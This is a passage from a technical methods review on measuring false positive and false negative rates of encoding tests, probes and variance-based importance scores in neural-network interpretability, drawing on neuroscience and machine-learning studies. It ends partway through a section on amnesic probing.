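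Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, found a further problem with shifts. His test compares the middle of one series with segments of the other, shifted by up to N steps in either direction, without wrapping the series around. A false positive occurs when the true alignment of two unrelated series scores highest. With N = 19 there are 39 alignments, but the false positive rate can be almost twice 1 in 39. If scores change smoothly with the shift, they form peaks, and a peak that is higher than everything within 19 steps on both sides can occur as often as once every 20 steps.

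Harris proved that the false positive rate never exceeds 1 in 20 in this case, as long as one of the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. In 1,000 simulations with unrelated series that switched between states, his test gave 10 false positives. A standard test that assumed independent samples gave a false positive most of the time.

#### Swapping documents or sessions

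The alternative is to pair the activations from one document with the variables from another. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did this with experimental sessions. They counted a neuron as tracking an action value only if its relation to the values from its own session was stronger than 95% of its relations to values from all sessions. The false positive rate for drifting neurons fell from 42% to the 10% expected by chance. But the test also found only 29% of the neurons that really tracked an action value, down from 42%.

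Swapping whole documents preserves their layout as well as their slow changes, because each token keeps its position. A relation that arises only because both series follow the same layout will survive the swap, so the test will correctly treat it as uninformative. But the test can be too strict for the same reason. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, pointed out that in their experiments the better option always switched sides after about 40 trials. Action values from different sessions therefore rose and fell together, and a neuron that tracked them in its own session would also seem to track them in others. Recipes that all list ingredients before instructions would cause the same problem when testing a language model.

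Shin and colleagues tested several methods on simulated neurons whose activity persisted from trial to trial about as much as in their recordings. Where 5% of neurons should have been positive by chance, a conventional test flagged more than 10%. Shuffling trials only within blocks lowered the rate but left it above chance. Four methods brought it to about 5%:

- swapping sessions
- generating artificial sessions from a model of the animal's behaviour
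- two ways of generating artificial neural activity with the same slow changes as the original

The two studies disagree about real neurons. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein swapped sessions, the proportion of basal ganglia neurons that seemed to track action values fell from 32% to 3.6%. Shin and colleagues still found more such neurons in several brain areas than chance would produce. Neither result can be checked, because no one knows which of the recorded neurons actually track action values.

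Their simulations also show how much an error rate depends on the strength of the drift. The two studies used similar conventional tests, but one found about four times the error rate expected by chance and the other about twice. A builder should therefore give the absent variable the same slow changes as the variables that researchers will study. The easiest way is to take real labels, such as the topic of each sentence, and assign them to the wrong documents.

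| Null distribution | What it preserves | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle single samples | only the set of values | too many false positives if both series change slowly |
| Circular shift | the order within each series | series with a trend or fixed layout, and short series |
| Swap whole documents or sessions | order and layout | too strict if documents share a layout, and needs many documents |
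| Generate new values from a known rule | whatever the rule specifies | the rule is wrong or incomplete |

A builder who wrote the generator can use the last method without guessing the rule. Researchers studying ordinary text usually have to choose between the second and third. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* that these methods are not interchangeable, because each tests a different hypothesis. They recommend deliberately pairing responses with the wrong part of the stimulus.

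Each variable needs its own null distribution because a single score threshold would favour variables that change slowly. In brain recordings from 121 people listening to a story, one of the variables that correlated most strongly with the activity was the sound's loudness, filtered to a very narrow range of slow frequencies. This filtered signal carries almost no information about speech, but it is easy to match because it changes so smoothly.

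Another approach is to keep the standard test but count fewer samples. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments*, did this for decoders that predicted a mouse's location. They measured how long a decoder's errors stayed correlated, which in one example was 46 time steps, and multiplied the estimated variance of the decoder's accuracy by that number. This is much faster than running thousands of shuffles, but only as reliable as the estimate of how long the correlation lasts.

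Builders who can generate their own inputs can avoid the problem by drawing each one independently, but the false positive rate they measure will be too low if researchers later apply the test to running text or speech.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network is a natural control for the claim that a network learned to represent a variable, because its weights still have their random starting values. But its layers still depend on the input, as in the experiment on BERT with random weights. An encoding test that detects a variable in such a layer can therefore be correct that the layer depends on the variable, even though the network didn't learn to represent it.

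Suppose a network's input consists of z and u, and each activation in an untrained layer is a randomly weighted sum of the two. On average, each variable explains half of the layer's variance. Training on a task that requires only z might then reduce u's share to 10%. A test on the trained network would still detect u, and a researcher might conclude that the network had learned to represent u even though training had removed most of it.

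The false positive rate for the learning claim is the share of untrained networks in which the test detects the variable. For a variable that strongly affects the input, this may be 100%. These networks can be used to measure false positives for dependence only if the variable has no path into the input.

A test of whether a network learned a variable has to compare the trained network with untrained ones that have the same architecture and receive the same inputs. For example, a researcher could count a variable as learned only if it explains a larger share of the variance in the trained network than in any of 20 untrained copies with different random weights. If training had made no difference, this would happen about 1 time in 21. The copies take little compute because they need no training. For a fine-tuned network, the right comparison is the pretrained network before fine-tuning, because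 comparing it with a random network would also attribute to fine-tuning everything learned in pretraining.

Even a high score in a trained layer can have little to do with what the network learned. Rane and colleagues found that the early layers of a skin-cancer classifier encoded whether a microscope lens had been inserted into an image, although no training image had contained one. They also followed a network as it learned to estimate people's ages from brain scans. Early in training, the position of the scanner accounted for most of the small share of variance that their variables explained. Later, age accounted for most of the explained variance. The true shares in that network are unknown, but someone testing it early in training could have attributed to training a variable that was merely present in the images.

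Random layers can also have the problem of dependent samples. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that random embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens in a transformer's first layer, preserved the shape of the correlations between nearby tokens. An unrelated variable that changes slowly can therefore also seem to be present in an untrained network.

### Repeated testing

A small language model might have 12 layers of 768 activations. Testing each activation for 20 variables requires 768 × 12 × 20 = 184,320 tests. If every variable is absent and each test has a 5% false positive rate, we should expect about 9,200 false detections. The hundred strongest could look convincing in a table even though all of them would be false.

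That is an average, and the number of false positives in any one network may be very different. When an absent variable resembles a feature that many activations share, hundreds of tests give false positives together, so one network might have 2,000 and another 20,000.

Scoring whole layers reduces the number of tests to 240 and the expected number of false detections to 12. But even with one test per variable, the chance of at least one false positive among 20 independent absent variables is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Readers therefore need to know whether a published rate of 5% means that 5% of variables or 5% of networks gave a false positive.

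The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Here it would require p-values below 0.00000027, which would take about 3.7 million shuffles to reach. Comparing each result with the best score from each shuffle, as for the choice of layer, takes only about a thousand shuffles and accounts for correlations between the tests.

Pospelov and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to the shuffled scores and used its tail to estimate very small p-values. The accuracy of these p-values depends on how well the curve fits the tail. For their main measure, the curve implied that 1.1% of shuffled scores would exceed a level that 1% actually exceeded. For correlations, the figure was 2.7%, which would have made the test too strict.

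The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a looser correction, limits the expected share of detections that are false instead of the chance of making any false detection. Suppose 10,000 of the 184,320 relations are real and a test finds 8,000 of them. At a limit of 5%, the test would also make about 420 false detections, compared with about 8,700 without correction. Researchers may accept 420 errors if they plan to follow up each detection, but they should not if they are reporting a single detection as a discovery.

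Pospelov and colleagues chose not to correct for the number of tests. They used a fixed threshold of 0.001 for each pair of neuron and behaviour, because with a correction the same relation could pass in a session with few recorded neurons and fail in one with many. This objection is reasonable, but without a correction the number of false detections grows with the number of tests. At a threshold of 0.001, the 184,320 tests would still produce about 184 false detections. Pospelov and colleagues therefore used their unrelated recordings to check, and estimated that 2–3% of their 9,598 detections were false.

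Their results also show how a search can involve repeated tests that are easy to overlook. Because the signal from a mouse's neurons lags behind its behaviour, they tried 17 to 25 delays for each pair and kept the one with the strongest relation. They did not repeat this search in the shuffles, so they compared the best of about 20 real scores with unselected shuffled scores. False detections rose from 1.4, 1.8 and 0.8 per 1,000 pairs to 5.1, 6.4 and 3.4. Requiring a minimum strength as well as a low p-value reduced them to 0.45, 0.60 and 0.06.

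Researchers who study artificial networks also search when they pick the best coding of a variable or the token position where it scores highest. As with the choice of layer, they have to repeat this search in each shuffle and each run on a planted network.

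## Measuring false negatives

Many of the corrections that remove false positives also make a test miss more real effects. To measure how many it misses, researchers run the test on networks whose activations depend on the variable and count the negative results. The false negative rate depends on the size of the effect, because a variable that accounts for 10% of the variance is far easier to find than one that accounts for 0.1%.

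### The dose experiment

The builder therefore plants the variable at several strengths, such as 10%, 3%, 1%, 0.3% and 0.1% of the activation variance, and runs the complete test on perhaps 100 networks at each strength. The detection rate, plotted against strength, starts at the false positive rate when the strength is zero and climbs towards 100% as the strength increases.

In a network with hand-set weights, a single weight, c, controls the strength of a variable. If the variable has a variance of 1 and the other sources of variance add up to V, the variable's share of the total variance is c²/(V + c²). In the example network, everything except u has a variance of 9, so a weight of 1 on u gives it a share of 10%, a weight of 0.30 gives 1%, and a weight of 0.095 gives 0.1%.

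A builder cannot set the strength directly in a trained network, but can add the scaled variable to the activations after training. This sets the added strength exactly against a realistic background, although training has not shaped how the network encodes the variable. The builder can instead change the training data and accept whatever strength results. In the skin-cancer classifiers that Rane and colleagues trained, as the share of melanoma training images with the microscope lens rose from 0% to 90%, ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the importance it assigned to all the artifacts and diagnoses. However, one network per training percentage is not enough to give a detection rate. The builder should plot detection against each network's true share, measured by intervention, rather than against the training percentage.

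For a very simple test, the curve follows from theory. The table gives detection rates for a test that correlates one variable with one activation over independent inputs, at the 5% significance threshold.

| Variable's share of the activation's variance | Detection rate with 500 inputs | Detection rate with 5,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 97% | 100% |
| 1% | 61% | 100% |
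| 0.3% | 23% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 61% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |

By convention, researchers often quote the weakest effect that a test finds 80% of the time. With 500 inputs, that effect is a share between 1% and 3%. Linear interpolation between the detection rates at those two shares, with the shares on a logarithmic scale, gives about 1.8%, close to the exact value of 1.6%. With 5,000 inputs, the exact value is 0.16%. In a real experiment with 100 networks per dose, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the builder may want extra doses near the share where the detection rate reaches 80%.

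A null result means little without the test's false-negative rate. Suppose two researchers both report that a layer shows no trace of speaker identity, one after testing 500 inputs and the other after testing 5,000. If speaker identity actually explained 0.3% of the variance in the layer's activations, the first researcher would miss it about three times in four, and the second almost never. The first researcher could make the report more useful by adding that the test detects shares of 1.6% or more at least 80% of the time.

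Requiring a minimum share for detection changes the curve. If the minimum is 1%, a variable planted at exactly 1% will be detected only about half the time, however large the sample, because the estimates scatter on both sides of 1%.

The figure also applies only to the kind of encoding the builder planted. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that evidence that one feature is represented linearly does not justify assuming that another is. If the builder plants every variable as a simple addition to the activations, the curve will be too optimistic for variables that networks encode in other ways.

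### Nonlinear codes

Suppose x and y are independent, each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an activation equals xy. The activation is y when x is 1 and −y when x is −1, and both average 0. The best prediction from x is therefore always 0, which gives an R² of 0. R² is also 0 for predictions from y alone and for a linear regression on x and y together. If the researcher adds xy as a column in the regression, R² becomes 1.

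More data does not help here. At a 5% threshold, the test will detect x in about 5% of networks, the same rate as for a variable that is absent.

The validation can hide this error. The true share defined by intervention is also zero for such products, so a builder who relied on it would count the negative result as correct. The yes-or-no check avoids this because changing x reverses the activation on every input.

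A researcher can add product columns to the regression, but 20 variables have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and every useless column lowers the held-out score. ICON would miss x too, because it assumes a linear encoding.

Products of this kind may not be rare. The survey lists a recurrent network that encodes token position concentrically. If position sets only the activations' distance from a central point and the token sets their direction, position multiplies the effect of the token. Position alone would then predict nothing, because the effects of tokens that point in all directions would cancel out on average.

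*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme case of a system using information that is hard to detect. A computer can calculate with homomorphically encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every intermediate step holds the information in a form designed to resist reading. These calculations are slow, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything similar. But they prove that a system can compute with a variable that no simple test would find, so a dose experiment covers only the codes that its builder thought to plant.

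### Poorly coded variables

An encoding model can also miss a variable because of how the researcher codes it. According to the survey, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. Suppose two activations hold a day's horizontal and vertical positions on such a circle. One-hot coding predicts both perfectly. If the researcher numbers the days from 1 to 7 instead, R² falls to 33%, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale.

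If the circle made up 3% of a layer's variance, the numbered days would explain only 1%, so a test that required at least 1% would miss the variable about half the time. A dose experiment reveals this kind of miss only if the builder plants the variable in one form and codes it in another for the regression. The same mismatch may occur with an ordinary network.

### Dilution

Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, each rescaled to a variance of 1. If one activation follows the variable perfectly and the other 999 are unrelated to it, the variable accounts for 0.1% of the layer's variance. A rule that requires at least 1% of the variance will miss the variable. Testing each activation separately will find it easily, because R² is 1 for the activation that follows it.

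If the variable instead accounts for 0.1% of the variance in each of the 1,000 activations, the layer's score is again 0.1%. Assuming the activations otherwise vary independently, single-activation tests with 500 inputs and a Bonferroni correction would detect the variable in at least one activation in only about a third of networks. Comparing the layer's score with shuffled scores detects the variable much more often, because chance fluctuations average out over the 1,000 activations. They average out less in a trained layer, where many activations rise and fall together.

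Testing activations individually also makes weak effects harder to detect. With a correction for 1,000 tests, an effect must explain 4.7% of a given activation's variance to be detected 80% of the time, compared with 1.6% without the correction.

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* groups correlated activations into a tree to test which of them predict an outcome. It tests the whole layer first, then smaller groups only inside groups that have passed. In a layer of 32 activations, the significance threshold shrinks from 5% for the whole layer to 0.6% for a group of four and 0.16% for a single activation. If two activations are near copies, neither adds much to the prediction once the other is available, so tests of single activations tend to miss both, but the group that contains them can still pass.

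Dilution is worse when a few directions dominate the raw variance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 2 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream held 90% of the variance after an early block of layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes models in which a single direction holds at least 93%. In such a model, a variable that accounted for half of the remaining variance would score at most 3.5%. Rescaling each activation helps if the dominant direction is confined to a few activations, but not if it is present in all of them.

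### Correlated variables

Tests based on unique variance miss variables that have close correlates. If the correlate has no effect of its own, the variable's unique variance equals its true share of the variance multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of that share, and a correlation of 0.99 leaves 2%.

With 500 inputs, the smallest share that the simple test detects 80% of the time rises from 1.6% to about 8% at a correlation of 0.9, and to about 44% at 0.99. The builder should therefore repeat the dose experiment at the correlations researchers will encounter in ordinary data.

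If two nearly identical variables both affect the activations, each may explain almost no unique variance, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Dropping both from the encoding model measures their joint contribution, but the result applies only to the pair, not to either variable alone.

### Too little data and too strong a penalty

An encoding model can miss a variable that needs many columns, even when the variable explains a large share of the variance. Suppose 100 columns describing a word account for 10% of a layer's variance. With 500 training examples and no penalty on the weights, errors in the 100 estimated weights add more prediction error than the columns remove, so the held-out score is below zero. With 5,000 examples, the score is about 8%.

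A ridge penalty reduces those errors but can also shrink a useful weight too far. For a rescaled variable uncorrelated with the others, the penalty multiplies the weight by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples and λ = 100, the variable loses less than 1% of its score. With λ = 10,000 it loses 83%, so a true share of 3% appears as 0.5%. A search can select a penalty this strong when most of the columns are useless, because the same λ applies to all of them.

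The builder can separate these causes by rerunning the test on the same networks, changing one thing at a time. If the detection rate rises with more training data, the sample was too small. If it rises only with new columns, the original columns described the variable poorly.

### Unequal shares for features that a network computes equally well

The causes so far concern the test or the choice of code, but ordinary training can also give two variables very different shares even when the network computes both without error. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several independent features of an input, each through its own output. Except in a few harder tasks, they trained until accuracy on new inputs exceeded 95% for every feature, and it often reached 100%.

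Their basic network received a few dozen binary inputs and had four hidden layers, the last with 64 activations. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. This extends the earlier product code to four variables. The remaining inputs were noise. For each feature, the experimenters fitted a linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from the feature's value, then scored it on separate data. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

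In the 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues, the networks learned both an easy and a hard feature perfectly, and both outputs read from the same layer in the same way. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the layer's variance, and the hard one only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

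Part of the gap came from learning order, since networks learn easy features first. When the experimenters trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest came from the many ways of computing the hard feature. A network may store intermediate results about the four inputs, and the final odd-or-even value does not predict these well. The experimenters therefore gave the regression a separate column for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four inputs. This closed the gap for networks that had learned the hard feature first, but made little difference for networks that had learned both features together.

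Lampinen and colleagues found similar inequalities for other reasons. A feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less of the variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers that reported eight features of a letter sequence one after another, features reported earlier tended to explain more of the variance. None of the eight explained much of it in the last layer of the encoder, which reads the sequence. But the decoder, which produces the answers, receives the sequence only through the encoder, so that layer must have contained the information needed for the answers. An encoding test that required a feature to explain a large share of the variance would have missed all eight.

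A researcher cannot correct for these inequalities with a simple rule. One type of image network gave colour, the easiest feature, a larger share than shape, while another type did the reverse. In the basic network, training with one common method and moderate dropout (switching off random activations) slightly favoured the hard feature by the end. The experiments also used small networks and artificial tasks, so the size of the gap in a large language model is unknown.

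### Why variance share is a poor measure of importance

A researcher who ranked features by their shares would put the easy feature well above the hard one, because its share was about ten times as large, although the network's task was to report both. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that both codes affected the network's answers by pushing the activations along the direction associated with each feature. A push along either direction could reverse the network's answer for that feature on every input without changing its answers for the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller push.

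*Variance Is Not Importance* describes the importance of a direction as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. By this formula, variance alone ranks directions correctly only if the output is equally sensitive to all of them. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a version of this for removing units from a network. If equal changes to any two units in a layer would affect the network's error equally, then ranking the units by variance gives the same order as ranking them by the harm from replacing each with its average.

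The available evidence suggests this condition often fails. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) pushed GPT-2's activations in a late layer along the eight directions with the most variance and along eight random directions. The random directions moved the output almost five times as much (0.56 against 0.12). The paper also kept only 32 high-variance directions, which held 99% of the variance in the final layer, and the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between) rose from 29 to 269. This shows that the hundreds of removed directions matter together, but not that any one of them matters much.

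*Variance Is Not Importance* instead reports that sensitivity in GPT-2 is about the same across all 768 dimensions, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. That conclusion does not follow, because under the paper's own formula, uniform sensitivity would make importance exactly as concentrated as variance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 directions selected by sensitivity captured a median of only 6–7% of the variance in vectors that stood for concepts, but changing the part of the vectors along those directions affected the tested task more than changing the rest. In the transformer with 63 known variables, Cagnetta and Acevedo likewise found a hidden symbol that explained at most about 10% of the variance in activations, even though a decoding probe could read it from them almost perfectly.

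There are good arguments for variance-based scores, several of them made by Lampinen and colleagues. A feature with a large share of the variance, such as the easy one in their network, affects the output, so the bias mainly causes researchers to miss features rather than invalidating what they find. Large shares also affect later learning. In the 2024 study, new classifiers trained on the activations relied more on the easy feature when both features predicted the new label equally well and reliably. Ignoring variance would introduce a different bias, because most directions in a layer may be noise. The basic network's last hidden layer has 64 activations and the network has two outputs, so at least 62 independent directions in that layer cannot affect the answers.

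These replies justify using variance share to describe what most of a layer's activity depends on, but not treating a small share as evidence that a variable is unimportant.

### The trade between the two error rates

Raising the minimum score that counts as a detection reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The table shows this tradeoff for the simple test with 500 inputs.

| Lowest R² that counts as a detection | False positive rate | False negative rate for a 3% share | False negative rate for a 1% share |
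|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 20% | 0.4% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 1% | 28% |
| 0.8% | 5% | 3% | 39% |
| 1.3% | 1% | 9% | 63% |
| 2.1% | 0.1% | 27% | 85% |

The best row depends on what the researcher will do with the detections. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate variables each account for 1% of an activation's variance and the other 900 are absent. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test finds about 61 real variables and 45 false ones. These detections are a useful shortlist for an intervention experiment, but a poor basis for publishing any one of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test finds about 15 real variables and one false one.

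More independent data reduces both false positives and false negatives. With 5,000 inputs, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would almost never miss a 1% share. But changing the threshold doesn't help the test detect the product code, for which the detection rate equals the false positive rate in every row.

Tests of whether one variable adds something beyond the others have a further limit. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* cites a proof by Shah and Peters (2020) for continuous variables. If a test keeps its false positive rate at 5% however the variables are related, it will detect any real effect at most 5% of the time. A usable test therefore has to assume something about how the variables are related, and its false positive rate may be higher than intended when the assumption is wrong.

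## Telling used variables from carried ones

Two copies of a network can have identical activations but use different variables. In the example network, the copy that outputs h1 uses z and only carries u, and the reverse is true of the copy that outputs h2.

An encoding model, a decoding probe or any other method that uses only the world variables and this layer's activations will give both copies the same score. Collecting more data or randomising the variables does not change this.

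The test gives the same result for two networks that are identical up to the layer under test, even if only one of them uses u. Suppose a builder makes 200 such pairs, where one network in each pair uses u and the other only carries it. If the test flags u in 180 of the networks that use it, it also flags u in their 180 partners. It therefore detects use 90% of the time and has a false positive rate of 90%, which is no better than flagging 90% of the networks at random. A stricter threshold lowers both rates equally.

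Networks from separate training runs also differ in their activations. Training may shrink variables that the output does not need, so a high score can be weak evidence that a network uses the variable. The strength of that evidence depends on the networks.

To do better, a researcher needs information from outside the layer, and the simplest kind is the output weights. If the output is a weighted sum of the ten activations, raising a variable by 1 changes the output by

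v1b1 + v2b2 + … + v10b10

Here b1 is the variable's joint regression coefficient for h1, v1 is the output weight of h1, and so on. In the copy whose output is h1, the sum is 1 × 2 = 2 for z and 0 × 1 = 0 for u. The sum can also be zero when every output weight is nonzero, because effects on different activations can cancel. The calculation requires correct coefficients and a linear path from the activations to the output, but most networks have nonlinear layers between them.

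### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander and colleagues gave an early demonstration that networks carry properties their task does not require. If a probe's accuracy reflected whether the network uses a property, it should fall when the property no longer helps in training. Besides the tense experiment described earlier, they ran one in which the subject of every training sentence was singular and another in which the object was. The table gives the probes' accuracy, averaged over four types of network. Guessing would score 50%.

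| Property | Initial word representations | Property varies in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | pretrained | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| Subject number | pretrained | 79.0% | 78.2% |
| Object number | pretrained | 74.8% | 73.8% |
| Tense | random | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| Subject number | random | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| Object number | random | 64.0% | 63.5% |

Holding a property constant lowered average accuracy by at most one point. The largest drop for any one type of network was 2.6 points. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising particular verbs or nouns, because the words that revealed the property in their training sentences did not appear in their test sentences.

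However, nobody knows whether the networks trained on varied sentences used tense or number. If they did not, the table compares two groups that merely carry the property. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that for most real datasets it is hard to establish which linguistic skills the task requires.

Their artificial strings, in which the network only has to compare the first letters of a premise and a hypothesis, avoid much of this problem. Besides the two versions described earlier, they used two in which the inserted letter c could help with the answer.

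| Where the experimenters inserted c | How c relates to the answer | Probe accuracy for c |
|---|---|---|
| half of all strings, at random | unrelated | 90.3% |
| premises that begin with a | unrelated, but correlated with a letter the task needs | 93.6% |
| premises and hypotheses that begin with a | can replace a as a clue | 91.1% |
| both strings whenever the answer is yes | gives the answer by itself | 100% |

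All four networks did the task perfectly. The probes were trained on separate strings with c inserted at random, so the probes could not infer c from the first letter.

The accuracies do not rise and fall with the usefulness of c. A cut-off of 92% would class c as used where it is unrelated to the answer, and as unused where it could serve as a clue. Only the version in which c gives the answer stands out, but the network may have ignored c there too and compared the first letters, which works just as well. Removing c from the test strings would have shown whether the network relied on it.

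Ravichander and colleagues also considered testing whether a network needs a property by suppressing that property during training. If the network still performs the task as accurately, it does not need the property. But a failure to suppress the property does not show that the network needs it. When they penalised networks for carrying the randomly inserted c, separate probes still decoded it with at least 94.5% accuracy at every penalty strength they tried.

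### Following a variable through the layers

A variable that affects the output has to persist in some form until the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend scoring several layers and checking whether the variable fades or persists. They tested this with the skin-cancer classifiers described earlier, all based on VGG-16, an image network pretrained on other pictures. Nine of the ten were trained with the microscope lens visible in some melanoma photographs, and the tenth, the clean classifier, was trained without it. The classifier trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma photographs was about 1.3 percentage points more accurate on test images with the lens than on the same images without it.

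They then scored the layers of every classifier on the same images, with the lens in 10% of the melanomas. ICON, the variance-splitting method described earlier, detected the lens in the early layers of both the clean classifier and the 40% classifier, as expected for an object visible in the images. The lens's share of the explained variance had faded by the fourth layer before the output in the clean classifier, but stayed large through to the output in the 40% classifier. Linear probes and concept activation vectors showed only slight and inconsistent differences between the two classifiers.

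#### Testing for false alarms

Rane and colleagues also scored the clean classifier on nine sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance it gave to the nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. The share assigned by the probe rose with the correlation, reaching 12%. A similar test added a timestamp that no classifier had seen in training and made it coincide increasingly with the lens. ICON again stayed below 1%, while one type of concept vector stayed near 9% and another ranged from 0.5% to 11%.

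These results count as false alarms only if the true importance is zero. Rane and colleagues assumed it was, because a classifier cannot learn to rely on something absent from its training images. But an unfamiliar object can still affect the output if it resembles something the classifier learned. They could have tested their assumption by adding the lens to each test image and recording how the predicted probabilities changed.

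The experiment also leaves ICON's false negative rate at high correlations unknown. Its only test of whether ICON could detect a lens that a classifier relied on used a correlation of 0.30 between the lens and melanoma. ICON gives shared variance to the stronger variable, so at a correlation of 0.94 it might credit the diagnosis with nearly all of the lens's contribution.

#### Does survival prove use?

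A network does not necessarily use a variable that survives in its hidden layers, even in the last one. The simulated ToyBrains images show this well because each variable's true share of importance is known. Thirteen variables affected the image but not the label. The table gives their combined share of the total true importance, as a range across the six versions of the generator.

| Layer | Share of the 13 variables irrelevant to the label |
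|---|---|
| First fully connected layer | 72–84% |
| Second fully connected layer | 32–46% |
| Output | 1–2% |

One step before the output, these variables still accounted for at least a third of the true importance, but at the output they accounted for almost none. A researcher who scored only the hidden layers would have seen their share decline without knowing that the decline would continue.

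A score for the output itself is much better evidence that the network uses a variable. If the experimenter randomises a variable and it predicts the output, the output depends on it. This does not show which hidden layer the effect passed through, because information may bypass a layer. Scoring the output probabilities, rather than the final layer, avoids counting some variables that do not affect the diagnosis. A classifier like this one ends with one number for each of nine diagnoses and converts these into probabilities. Adding 2 to all nine numbers leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a variable that shifts them all equally accounts for variance in the final layer without affecting the diagnosis.

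Fading also does not prove that the network doesn't use a variable. A hidden layer may hold the variable in a nonlinear form, or in a small share of its variance that later layers amplify. In the skin-cancer classifiers, the 18 artifacts and diagnoses left about 80% or more of the variance in every hidden layer unexplained, and that variance could easily include a contribution that a linear method would miss.

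#### Follow-up tests on brain scans

Because ICON is observational, Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests. They did this for two networks trained on brain scans, one of which identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Using ICON, they found that the share explained by sex grew towards the output, where it exceeded that of any other variable. When they retrained the network on people among whom sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This is good evidence that most of the original network's above-chance accuracy depended on the correlation between sex and drinking, but it is indirect because retraining produces a new network.

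The other network estimated people's ages. Rane and colleagues examined eight variables that ICON or the probe had ranked highly. For six of these, they compared the network's error in two matched groups, one where the variable was unrelated to age and one where the usual relation held. The errors never differed by more than 0.07 years.

They also tested whether the network's estimate was still related to each variable after accounting for age and the other seven variables. The estimate was still related to three, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age. Employment status, which the probe had ranked first, was not among them. Both tests use the network's output, so the argument from identical activations does not apply to them. However, an unrecorded cause could still produce a relation between a variable and the estimate.

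### Testing relevance as well as activations

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* distinguishes information that a single network uses from information it only carries. Its method, CUTTIE, tests whether a network's units help predict a measured response, such as the activity of a piece of DNA, whereas an encoding model predicts the units from world variables. The paper's simulation is still useful here because the true role of each of the 32 units is known.

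CUTTIE can test either activations or relevance scores. The researcher calculates relevance by working backwards from the output, dividing it among the units according to what each contributed. In the simulated network, the output is a sum over the units the network uses, so the relevance of each of these units is its term in the sum. A unit the network does not use has zero relevance on every input.

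| Units | Pattern affects the response | Network uses the unit | Test on activations | Test on relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | yes | yes | detected | detected |
| 9–16 | yes | no | detected | removed before testing |
| 17–24 | no | yes | not detected | not detected |
| 25–32 | no | no | not detected | removed before testing |

The researchers generated 200 datasets for each setting. The chance of any false detection in a dataset stayed close to the intended 5%, and with 2,000 or more examples, CUTTIE found nearly all the target units and groups of units. When the researchers instead picked the units with the largest average scores, they included at least one wrong unit in almost every dataset.

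The relevance score, not the statistical test, distinguishes used units from unused ones. In a trained network, a unit's relevance is rarely exactly zero, so researchers would again need a tolerance.

The relevance test also misses all of units 17 to 24. The study calls these units shortcuts because the network relies on them even though their patterns do not affect the response. CUTTIE is designed to find units that are both informative and used, so it should miss the shortcuts. But someone checking whether a network relies on something it shouldn't would want to find these units, and for that purpose the test's false negative rate is close to 100%.

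The results changed in a variation where each shortcut's pattern had a correlation of 0.5 with a pattern that affects the response. Testing each unit's activations separately flagged shortcuts in nearly every dataset once there was enough data, while CUTTIE, which takes the rest of the layer into account, kept false detections near 5%.

With relevance scores and at least 2,000 examples, however, CUTTIE also flagged shortcuts 21 to 24, which stand in for informative units that had dropped out of the comparison. The study counts these detections as correct, but concluding from them that the shortcuts' patterns affect the response would be wrong in all four cases. CUTTIE rarely flagged shortcuts 17 to 20, which have the same correlation with informative units, because those units remained in the comparison.

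### Removing a variable from the activations

A more direct way to test use is to change the activations and observe the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's final hidden layer and measured how well the model could still predict words.

They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. If w is the direction the classifier relies on, scaled to length 1, they replaced each list of activations h with

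h′ = h − (w · h)w

Removing the classifier's direction, w, gives all the activations the same component along w and leaves their components at right angles to w unchanged. The researchers then trained a new classifier on the resulting activations, removed its direction too, and continued until no classifier was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. For a property with many possible labels, each round removed several directions.

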